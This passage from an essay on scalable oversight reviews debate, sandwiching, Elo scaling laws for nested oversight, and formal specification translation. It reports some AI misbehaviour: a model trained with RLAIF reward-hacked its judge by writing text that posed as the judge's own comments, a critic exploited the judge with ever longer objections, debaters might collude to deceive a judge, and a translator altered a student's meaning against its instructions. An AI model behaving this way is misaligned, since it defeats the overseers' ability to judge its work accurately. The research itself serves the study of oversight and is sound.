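The question tree scored highest with every model. The gain of up to 54% that Zhou and colleagues report is Gemini's improvement over ordinary conversation (from 0.359 to 0.554). Ordinary conversation was a weak comparison for Gemini, which did better with no conversation at all, and the question tree's gain over that result was 19%. GPT-5 gained 33% over conversation and 39% over no conversation, while Claude gained only 9% and 4%.

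Both the question format and the tree seem to help. In a test on the first two branches, switching to multiple-choice and ranking questions without the tree improved the score for core functions by 4.7%. Adding the tree, with a smaller model to update it, raised the improvement to 11.7%. Scores rose steadily as the user answered more questions.

The benefit carried over to websites that Claude Opus 4.5 built from the documents. Sites built from the question tree's documents satisfied 65.6% of the requirements, compared with 33.8% for sites built from documents written with no conversation. A language model did this scoring too, though human judges also gave the question tree's sites higher scores.

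### How far to trust the simulated users

The main results depend on how well a language model can stand in for a confused customer. Zhou and colleagues checked this by having people answer the same multiple-choice and ranking questions as the model. Human annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the questions, and on those, DeepSeek-R1 matched their answer 68% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude were worse at playing the customer because they did not answer that they didn't know or didn't care.

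The check on the scoring was weaker because it didn't show whether a professional would have given the same scores. Three language models agreed with one another on 87% to 90% of judgements, and human annotators found only 0.5% of the scoring criteria unreasonable. These results show that the criteria made sense and that the models applied them similarly.

One real non-expert also used the system on ten cases, and the scores again rose with the number of questions. The researchers gave this person the target documents too, so even here they had decided what the user wanted. One case called for a tool that warns people when a website becomes slow. The system asked how sensitive the warnings should be, how to define "slow" and which regions to cover. The user picked the recommended option for the first two, which for the definition of "slow" meant letting the system decide.

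That is a sensible reply from somebody who doesn't know how engineers measure speed, but it returns the decision to the model. The document's user-experience section then left out two of the target's requirements, an API and a command-line interface. When people can accept a recommendation without understanding it, some of the apparent supervision is the same deference that Recchia and colleagues found.

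A simulated user also has an advantage over a ward manager because it starts with a complete description of its preferences. The manager may not know that she cares about whole weekends off until she sees a rota that splits them. The question tree could help her discover this, but only if the translator asks about weekends. The experiment didn't test users whose preferences were still unclear.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure the knowledge gap between the users and the models. They did not ask people to write the document alone, which would have given a baseline like the 57.2% in Bowman's experiment. They also did not have a professional write one under the same conditions. The abstract's claim that non-experts reached an expert level is therefore hard to assess, and the best average score still left a third of the requirements unmet.

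The team also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. One version was trained only to reduce how often the simulated user said it didn't care, which is feedback a real user could give. Its score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536 with Gemini writing the document and from 0.616 to 0.629 with GPT-5. Adding rewards based on the target document raised the scores to 0.559 and 0.659, but those rewards break the sandwiching rule, because the target stands in for the expert and should not be available during training.

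Because the system builds each question on earlier answers, it may amplify an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal. Zhou and colleagues warn of this risk and don't intend the system for safety-critical work. If the ward manager accepted a pay band as the definition of "senior" in her second answer, every later question about supervision on the ward would start from that definition.

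## How fast does oversight fail as the gap grows?

Experiments with human participants usually cover only one or two sizes of knowledge gap, too few to show a trend. Researchers looking for a trend often replace the people with language models so they can repeat a test with weaker and stronger judges. They then have to assume that a weak model fails in roughly the way a person would.

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this with 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Each question had two possible answers, and a judge model had to pick one. They compared three arrangements:

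- In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge reads the transcript.
- In consultancy, a single copy argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The team ran each question twice, assigning the consultant the right answer once and the wrong answer once.
- In direct answering, the judge decides alone.

The strong model was Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (roughly equal), and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. For three datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, so the gap was partly in information. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Both sides saw the same text in these, so the gap was only in ability. The last dataset included images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

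### Where debate beat answering alone

Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline, because their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Direct answering is a stronger baseline, and whether debate beat it depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, article hidden from judge | Debate compared with direct answering, same text for both |
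|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the judge and the debaters saw the same text, debate helped only at a moderate capability gap, if at all. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. They think debate helped the two judges in between only slightly or not at all, and four judges are too few to establish a pattern.

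Hiding the articles from the judge made debate look more useful because the debaters could quote passages the judge needed. Yet the debates passed on only part of the text, and even Gemma 7B did best when it read the article itself.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people would use it. On questions without a hidden article or images, the strong model chose correctly 84% of the time. When it argued alone as a consultant, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on the judge's verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. In debate, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more right ones.

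Researchers can also widen the gap by keeping the same judge and using stronger debaters. When they did, judges became slightly more accurate, mostly on questions with a hidden article. This is mildly encouraging, but the main judge in this test, Gemini Pro 1.5, was at least as capable as every debater. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, described follow-up work with trained debaters and a better-calibrated judge. In that work, stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate only under debate, not under the other methods.

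Kenton and colleagues did not train any model on the judges' verdicts. Their debaters had also already been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. A model trained to win debates might be harder to judge.

### Equal gaps with different results

With newer models, a gap in problem-solving ability does not by itself predict whether debate will help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker judge used the problem, the solution and the critic's response to decide whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first copy defended its solution without a critic.

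The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are right.

| Task | Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gap in points | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 8.5 | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
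| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but debate helped in only one of them. It also helped in the two pairs with the widest gaps. The successes and failures differed in how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two failures, the critic was no better, or better by less than one point, so the judge had little to gain from it.

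Judges also had to check what the critic said. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, when it mostly summarized what the critic had said. The judges in the three successful pairs kept checking and approved fewer wrong solutions as a result.

The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not a general law. If the hypothesis holds for specifications, a ward manager would benefit from a second model's criticism only if the model were better than she is at spotting an unfaithful specification and she checked its objections. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments judged a specification.

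### How human judges compare

People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The five experiments involved 507 non-experts. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

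People judging alone were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. That improvement is substantial, but 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing between two answers. Consulting a single adviser did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after.

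Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one claim helped people judge a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues estimated that the gap between debater and judge was largest for people and small open models, and smallest for commercial models such as these two. But they compared models using general leaderboards and had no common scale for people and models, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results came from the size of the gap rather than the kind of judge.

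### Training against a judge that stays the same

When a model trains on a judge's verdicts, the capability gap between them can widen during training because only the model improves. The model may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this by using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The Flash model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

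Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. The model had learned to write text that persuaded the judge, including comments that posed as the judge's own. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticized each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

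Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, but they measure from the model trained without a critic:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Measured from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, the usual baseline, PGR is about 0.76 with the critic and 0.56 without. Debate raises peak accuracy by only about two points, so its greater practical value is that accuracy does not collapse if training runs past the best point.

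The researchers then made the judge weaker by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts became unreliable much sooner. Letting the first model answer the critic raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with one criticism. The extra round had not helped the normal judge, just as further rounds had not helped Elasky and colleagues' judges. A weaker judge may need more of the argument spelled out.

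Debate also gave the critic a way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the team limited its word count. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of exploitation would be the default without restrictions. They contrast their findings with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the model's accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse.

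### Putting the gap on a common scale

These studies do not give a rate at which oversight fails, because each measures the gap in its own way. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate one. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it, and give each an Elo rating for its role. If the overseer's rating is E_o and the stronger model's is E_s, then:

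chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_s − E_o)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and each 400-point deficit divides its odds by ten. A 200-point deficit divides the odds by 10^0.5, or about 3.16, so the chance is 1/4.16, or 24%. A 400-point deficit gives 1/11, or 9%, and an 800-point deficit gives 1/101, or 1%.

These percentages follow from how the Elo scale works and would be the same for chess players. Experiments are needed to find how much of a gap in general ability carries over to the game itself. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. On that scale, a 400-point gap means people would prefer the weaker model's answer about one time in eleven.

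Engels and colleagues assume that skill at any particular game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level g₁, a player cannot play properly, and small gains in general ability make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line. Above g₂, the player has mastered the game and cannot improve. If g is general ability and E₁ and E₂ are the lowest and highest skill ratings:

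- skill = E₁ when g is at or below g₁
- skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = E₂ when g is at or above g₂

The slope α is how many points of skill each point of general ability adds. If α is 0.5, a 400-point difference in general ability produces a 200-point difference in skill. If two players are both above g₂, even a large difference in general ability produces no difference in skill.

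The team checked this pattern on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by adding 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game. The programs' ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve well.

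### What happened in the debate game

In the debate game, the overseer was a judge that won by picking the right answer after two copies of another model had argued for three rounds. Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four datasets. In their main results, on questions about common misconceptions, judges with higher general ability had higher ratings, but debaters' ratings changed little with ability. We would expect this when both debaters are the same model, since a more persuasive debater also faces a more persuasive opponent.

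Two other datasets gave similar results. On the fourth, which has yes-or-no reading comprehension questions, both judges' and debaters' ratings were mostly flat. So a judge's general ability helped on some kinds of question but not all.

The team used fitted lines like these to estimate how often oversight would succeed in four games when the stronger model led by 400 points in general ability. The estimates ranged from 9.4% to 51.7%, with debate the highest. But a judge who guesses between two answers succeeds 50% of the time, so the 51.7% is no evidence that debate provides useful oversight across such a gap. The estimates for the other three games were all below 14%, and all four estimates fell further as the gap widened.

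These numbers are projections rather than measurements. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap in the experiments was 274 points, and the estimates at 400 extend the fitted lines beyond it. The estimates also assume that developers cross the gap in whatever number of steps works best, but the experiments tested only single steps.

### Crossing the gap in several steps

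In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The bootstrapping experiment in chess had a similar structure, but each model trained the next, whereas in nested oversight each model has to win an oversight game against the next. If any step fails, the chain fails, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

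Engels and colleagues work out the simplest case, where each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both overseers and the models they oversee. Let G be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and A the advantage in rating that an overseer has over an opponent of equal general ability. At each step, the opponent is G/n points ahead in general ability, but the overseer gets A points back. Then:

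chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

If G is 400 and the overseer also has a 400-point advantage, the two cancel out in a single step, and the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. With two steps, the gap is only 200 points in each, so the advantage gives the overseer a net lead of 200. Its chance of winning each step is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%, and its chance of winning both is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%. Without the advantage, the overseer is 200 points behind in each of the two steps, so its chance of winning is 24% for each and only 6% for both.

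| Number of steps | Each step, 400-point advantage | Whole chain | Each step, no advantage | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer, but they also add games it has to win. Without an advantage, the overseer is behind however small the steps are, so its chance in each game stays below 50%, and every added step lowers its chance of winning them all. With a 400-point advantage, its chance in each game can rise towards 91%, which is high enough for a second step to improve its overall chance. A third step doesn't make each game easier by enough to offset the risk of losing the extra one.

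By the same formula, two steps are better than one at a gap of 400 points only if the overseer's advantage is more than about 174 points. At a gap of 800, an advantage of about 39 is enough, but only because a single step rarely succeeds. At that advantage, one step and two steps both succeed about 1% of the time, so a slightly larger advantage makes two steps the better choice but still very likely to fail.

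Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight tasks so that overseers start with an advantage and gain more from general ability than the models they oversee. Where overseers gain more, as in debate, the best number of oversight steps rises with the capability gap.

### How far to trust the estimates

The theory treats each step as a separate game, but the outcome of one step may affect the next. This could make the whole chain more or less reliable than the formula suggests. For instance, if two overseers share a blind spot, both may miss the same problem, and multiplying their separate chances would give the wrong answer.

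Engels and colleagues prompted the stronger models to act as adversaries instead of training them to do so, because many of the models were proprietary and the team could not retrain them. In debate, they assumed that the two copies of a model would really oppose each other, though advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. They also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of general ability, because people's votes may reflect their preferences as well as the model's capability.

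The games also have a stronger side that tries to win by defeating oversight. Whether the results apply to a human-blind solver depends partly on whether it could or would do anything similar.

### Checks that work against any opponent

Oversight does not have to get worse as the model being overseen gets stronger if the overseer can check its work without relying on persuasion. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person with limited time and skill who reviews a claim from a model with unlimited computing power. The person runs a series of checks, rejects the claim if one fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model does, the person can limit the risk of ever accepting one.

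One example is a conference schedule. If the organizer picks one of its J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. A more persuasive model cannot lower that probability, because the organizer chooses the requirement at random and the records do not change.

The same approach would work for some of the ward manager's rules. If a bad rota breaks one requirement in twenty, each random check has a 5% chance of exposing it, and the chance that it passes 60 independent checks is 0.95^60, or about 5%. But if the manager wrongly fails 1% of the entries she checks, the chance that a perfect rota passes all 60 checks is 0.99^60, or only about 55%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, each extra check gives more protection against false claims but also another chance to reject a true one.

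Random checks also often miss rare faults. If a rota breaks only one of 400 requirements, 60 random checks have about a 14% chance of finding it. A proof checker avoids both problems because it tests every requirement without tiring. Zhang and colleagues list proof assistants among the tools that can provide reliable checks.

The researchers derived their guarantees mathematically and have not yet tested them with people. In simulations where a second language model reviewed answers, the ones it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The simulations used difficult exam questions, where checks had no guaranteed chance of exposing a wrong answer.

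## Do these findings carry over to a solver that knows nothing about people?

Nearly all the language models in these experiments, whether students, debaters or judges, had learned from text that people wrote. A solver that knows nothing about people has not learned from such text, and a program checks its work. These differences matter little when a person relies on the translator, but a lot when the translator gives the solver a specification. They matter in a different way when someone has to read the solver's answer.

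### A translator that already understands people

The experiments apply best to the person and the translator. The ward manager is in much the same position as the non-experts in the sandwiching experiments, so she is likely to make the same mistakes and should benefit from the same help. For example, asking people multiple-choice and ranking questions probably helps as much when the answers go into a specification as when they go into a website's requirements document.

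The translator's prior knowledge also helps her, because a model trained on human text probably already represents much of what people mean by a fair rota, so her description only has to elicit it.

But the same knowledge can lead a translator to replace an odd request with a sensible one. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's written proof into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). Often, the model fixed a small error because Lean would not accept the statement otherwise, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong. The other main cause was vague or trivial steps, which the model turned into stronger claims than the student had made.

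Suppose the ward manager wants one nurse to work every Sunday because the nurse asked to. A translator might "correct" this to an even share of Sundays. The manager would have little reason to suspect the change, because the specification would be valid and the translator's description would sound reasonable.

Sometimes a request doesn't make clear what the person meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how AI systems solved one version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős before anyone was sure which version he intended. Participants in an online forum then agreed on an interpretation, and the AI systems solved that one too. A better translator could not have known which version he intended, because the information it needed was not in the request.

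### Proving has an exact test and stating does not

The case for allowing a large capability gap between translator and solver starts with the proof checker. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student learned the task from the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. A formal solver doesn't need such labels, because it can attempt proofs and train on those the checker accepts, however bad the translator is at mathematics. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that this rules out Goodhart's law when checking proofs, because "a proof checker cannot be flattered". On this view, PGR is the wrong measure for the solver, and developers could make the solver as much better than the translator at solving problems as they are able to.

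The chess results seem to be the closest warning, but they are weak evidence for a limit on how strong the solver can be. Chess also has exact right answers and rewards search, and recovery there fell towards zero as the gap grew. However, the students learned from moves that a weak supervisor had chosen. A translator would supply something more like the rules of chess and the definition of checkmate, and a program can learn to play very well from those alone. The chess pattern would apply if developers used the translator's judgement to train the solver, for example by having the translator choose the better of two valid rotas, which is a good reason not to train a solver that way.

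Skill at stating problems may also level off, as skill at the counting game did in Engels and colleagues' tests. Once a translator can correctly state every request of some kind, a stronger solver doesn't require a better translator for those requests. The requests on one hospital ward may involve only a few dozen kinds of condition, and a good model might learn them all. Restricting the subject should help. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved mathematical conjectures, uses only conjectures about integer sequences to reduce the risk of mistranslation. Models can already sometimes write a better statement than a benchmark's reference. In an algebra example from *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026), one side of the reference statement was always true and so expressed no real condition, while the same side of a model's version did.

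In general, though, there is little sign of levelling off. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) had Lean experts check the output of two specialized translation models on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems drawn largely from mathematics competitions. A language model had judged one of them, Herald, to be 97% accurate, but the experts put it at 66%. The better model, Kimina, was right on 91% of the test problems with the benchmark's original wording, and on 75% after Ospanov and colleagues restored the full competition wording. *AIProver* (2026) describes a newer and larger case, a formalization by Claude, in which expert reviewers found that Claude was good at repairing individual proofs but wrote poor definitions.

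*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why writing formal statements may lag behind proving them. A prover gets a definite verdict on every attempt, but no known test of whether two formal statements mean the same thing is both reliable and able to handle most real cases. A strict test rejects statements that differ only in form, such as one with m + 0 and another with 0 + m. A test that accepts any proof of equivalence treats all true statements as the same, so 1 + 1 = 2 becomes equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. One compromise is right 98% of the time when it declares two statements equivalent, but it finds only 48% of the real equivalences. It also needs a correct formal version to compare with, which the ward manager's request doesn't have.

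Developers can therefore train solvers on an exact signal, but translators only on an approximate one. If that continues, the gap in ability is likely to grow even without anyone intending it. Min and colleagues report that this has already happened in hardware verification, where mature tools handle most of the proving and the bottleneck is writing specifications.

A solver that knows nothing about people may be less far ahead of its translator than today's best provers, which do know about people. *ProofGap* (2026) tested models on single missing steps in proofs, with eight attempts at each. The weakest general-purpose model filled 65% of the gaps, while the best specialized prover filled only 40%. The specialized provers had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size may explain much of the difference. But a specialist did well in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research-level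 statements in Lean that was started at Google DeepMind. AlphaProof, which has only 3 billion parameters but searches through many possible proofs, proved 48.7% of a set of 100 statements. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% when it had to answer in one go and 68% when it could use Lean as it worked.

### Why the solver passes errors on

The argument against a large gap is that the solver lacks the knowledge it would need to correct the translator's mistakes. Student models corrected their supervisors' mistakes because they already knew much of the task, and in Yao and colleagues' experiments, students with too little pretraining showed essentially no gain. A solver that knows nothing about people may know a great deal of mathematics, but that doesn't help it work out what a ward manager means by "senior".

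Under the misfit bound's assumptions, a student model improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor's labels. By analogy, a solver that meets a specification exactly has zero misfit, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement, and the translator's mistakes pass through to the answer.

Charikar and colleagues' theorem applies to a solver only by analogy, and the analogy holds in some ways but not others. The theorem concerns students that learn from labels to predict numbers, whereas a solver takes a list of conditions and returns something that satisfies them.

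A student with zero misfit can only match its supervisor, but a specification usually allows many answers. Suppose 1,000 rotas satisfy the ward manager's specification and she would be happy with 700 of them (both numbers are invented). A solver that picks one at random will please her 70% of the time. A solver that favours simple repeating patterns might please her always or never, depending on whether the simplest pattern splits somebody's weekends. Because nothing steers a solver with zero misfit towards the 700 good rotas, its result can be better or worse than the specification would lead us to expect.

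The analogy also leaves out the fact that a solver, unlike a student that answers every question, may fail to find a solution or may prove that none exists. Suppose the translator specifies two senior nurses on each of three daily shifts, but the ward employs only three senior nurses, who each work one shift a day. The solver can prove that no such rota exists, and the proof requires no knowledge of nurses. The translator then has a reason to recheck the specification. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) uses a related test, in which the prover tries to derive "False" from the translator's assumptions. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from them.

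These tests work on specifications that are too demanding or contradictory. They can't detect that the translator has used a pay band in place of experience, because the scheduling problem is just as consistent either way. For errors like this, experiments on real pairs support the analogy. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that translate problems for Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Z3 is conventional software with no training data, so it knows nothing about people.

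In their main test, Singh and colleagues compared 950 translations of 197 problems with a reference translation for each problem, using Z3 to check whether either version could be true while the other was false. In 260 cases, the two versions differed in meaning, yet Z3 gave the same verdict on both. Reversing a single "greater than" sign can cause this. A method that looks only at the verdict cannot distinguish these translations from correct ones that get the same verdict.

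A language model that read the problem and its translation together did much better. Singh and colleagues trained it on translations that Z3 had already compared with the references, and it then ranked a correct translation above a wrong one 96% of the time. A vote among five samples scored 86%. Translating back into ordinary language, the way a translator would normally show its work to the ward manager, scored only 58% on a related set of problems. A model that understood the request could therefore detect mistakes that the solver could not.

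### How often a checked answer settles the wrong question

Whether a stronger solver makes the problem worse depends on how hard the unfaithful specifications are to solve. Let f be the share of specifications that are faithful, a the solver's success rate on faithful specifications, and b its success rate on unfaithful ones. Among the answers that pass the checker, the share that answer the wrong question is:

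(1 − f)b / (fa + (1 − f)b)

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are the results for 1,000 requests if the translator gets 90% of specifications right.

| Unfaithful specifications | Solver | a | b | Answers to the right question | Answers to the wrong question | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard | Weaker | 0.30 | 0.05 | 270 | 5 | 1.8% |
| Mostly hard | Stronger | 0.95 | 0.60 | 855 | 60 | 6.6% |
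| Many trivially easy | Weaker | 0.10 | 0.40 | 90 | 40 | 31% |
| Many trivially easy | Stronger | 0.95 | 0.60 | 855 | 60 | 6.6% |

If mistranslations usually add a condition that is hard to meet, the weaker solver fails on most of the unfaithful specifications and returns no answer. The stronger solver solves many of them, so the share of wrong answers rises. If mistranslations usually drop a condition, the weaker solver can already solve the resulting easy specifications, but few of the faithful ones. The stronger solver solves more of the faithful ones, so the share of wrong answers falls.

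For a given translator, the share depends only on the ratio of b to a. If a solver could answer every specification, faithful or not, the ratio would be 1 and the share would be 1 − f, or 10% here. Only a better translator could then reduce the share. The number of wrong answers rises in both cases, from 5 to 60 and from 40 to 60, which matters to anyone who acts on every answer that passes the checker.

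Some unfaithful specifications are impossible to satisfy. If they all were, b would be 0 and no checked answer would be wrong. A stronger solver's failures would then be more likely to come from bad specifications. With f = 0.9 and a = 0.30, the solver would fail on 730 of 1,000 requests, and about 14% of those failures would be due to a bad specification. With a = 0.95, it would fail on 145, and 69% of those failures would be due to a bad specification. This is an advantage of a large gap, because failure becomes a good reason to check the translation.

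### Specifications that are too hard or too easy

Translation models make both kinds of error. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), AI agents translated textbook material into Lean. They sometimes left out an assumption that the textbook had introduced far from the theorem that needed it, which made the theorem impossible to prove. They also wrote statements so loose that later results became trivial. In one case, an agent kept failing to complete a proof because an earlier definition was wrong, and it could not tell whether the definition was wrong or the proof was just hard.

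*AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false goals that AI agents wrote for a library on the theory of machine learning. One used a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve, which works if the curve only falls but not if it rises partway along. All three goals survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The agent kept reporting that it had no proof and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. A strong solver might have saved time by proving the goals false.

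Other unprovable statements come from translators that guess. If a question asks for the smallest number with some property, a translator may fill in a number and ask the solver to prove it correct. *Sage* (2026) found false goals in 80.6% of the rejected drafts from models with no rule against guessing. The translator can instead state only that such a number exists, but this can make the specification too easy, because a prover can sometimes prove it with a logical trick, without finding the number.

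Two experts who analysed errors in 100 model-written statements for *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) found a less dramatic weakening, in which statements kept only one direction of an "if and only if". A constructed example in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows both kinds of error in formal versions of one theorem, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One version does not exclude the empty set, so it is false. Another is trivially true and has nothing to do with maxima. A prover that succeeds on the trivial version reports the same success as it would for the faithful one.

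The mix of errors varies a lot between collections. *Formal Conjectures* uses both human and AI-assisted translations. Its maintainers audited 100 statements and found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. This is close to the "mostly hard" case in the table.

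MiniF2F was closer to the easy case. Ospanov and colleagues found only 16 unprovable statements in the original benchmark but 81 excessively simplified ones, most or all of which people had written. They compared provers on the simplified and restored versions of the same 45 test problems. The weakest prover solved 21 simplified versions and 10 restored ones, while the strongest solved 42 simplified and 36 restored. The advantage on simplified problems, measured as the ratio of simplified to restored versions solved, therefore shrank from about 2.1 to about 1.2 as the provers improved, as it does in the table.

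Errors can also distort measurements of the solver's ability. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) corrected 20 flawed statements that no prover could have proved. One prover then solved three of them and another solved two. The team also found that provers scored lower on a benchmark after people had removed weakened statements from it. A solver's published score may therefore be too high or too low, which makes the capability gap harder to estimate.

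### Five provers behind one translator

Ospanov and colleagues also came close to testing the calculation on real pairs, although they wanted to evaluate a benchmark rather than measure a capability gap. They combined two translators with five provers and counted the proofs twice, first including every proof that Lean accepted and then leaving out proofs of oversimplified problems. The difference between the two counts, divided by the first, gives the share of accepted proofs that were for oversimplified problems. These are the results for the Kimina translator on the test problems.

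| Prover | Proofs accepted | Proofs of the intended problem | Wrong-question share, original benchmark | Wrong-question share, full competition wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 42.2% | 24.2% | 43% | 6% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.0% | 27.9% | 42% | 5% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 60.2% | 35.2% | 42% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.7% | 40.2% | 42% | 6% |
| Goedel-V2 | 77.5% | 49.2% | 37% | 6% |

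The strongest prover completed almost twice as many proofs as the weakest, but the share of proofs that answered the wrong question was nearly the same for every prover except the last, where it was slightly lower. The number of proofs that answered the wrong question rose from about 44 to 69 out of 244 problems. Correcting the wording of the problems had a far larger effect, reducing the share from around 40% to around 6% for every prover.

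On this evidence, the translator's input matters much more than the prover's strength. But this conclusion is tentative. Experts had already removed translations that did not match the benchmark's wording, so most of the remaining errors probably came from that wording rather than from the translator. All five provers were also fairly small language models, and none was human-blind. The table therefore covers a narrow range of solvers and gives little evidence of what a much stronger one would do.

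### When an easy answer is a warning

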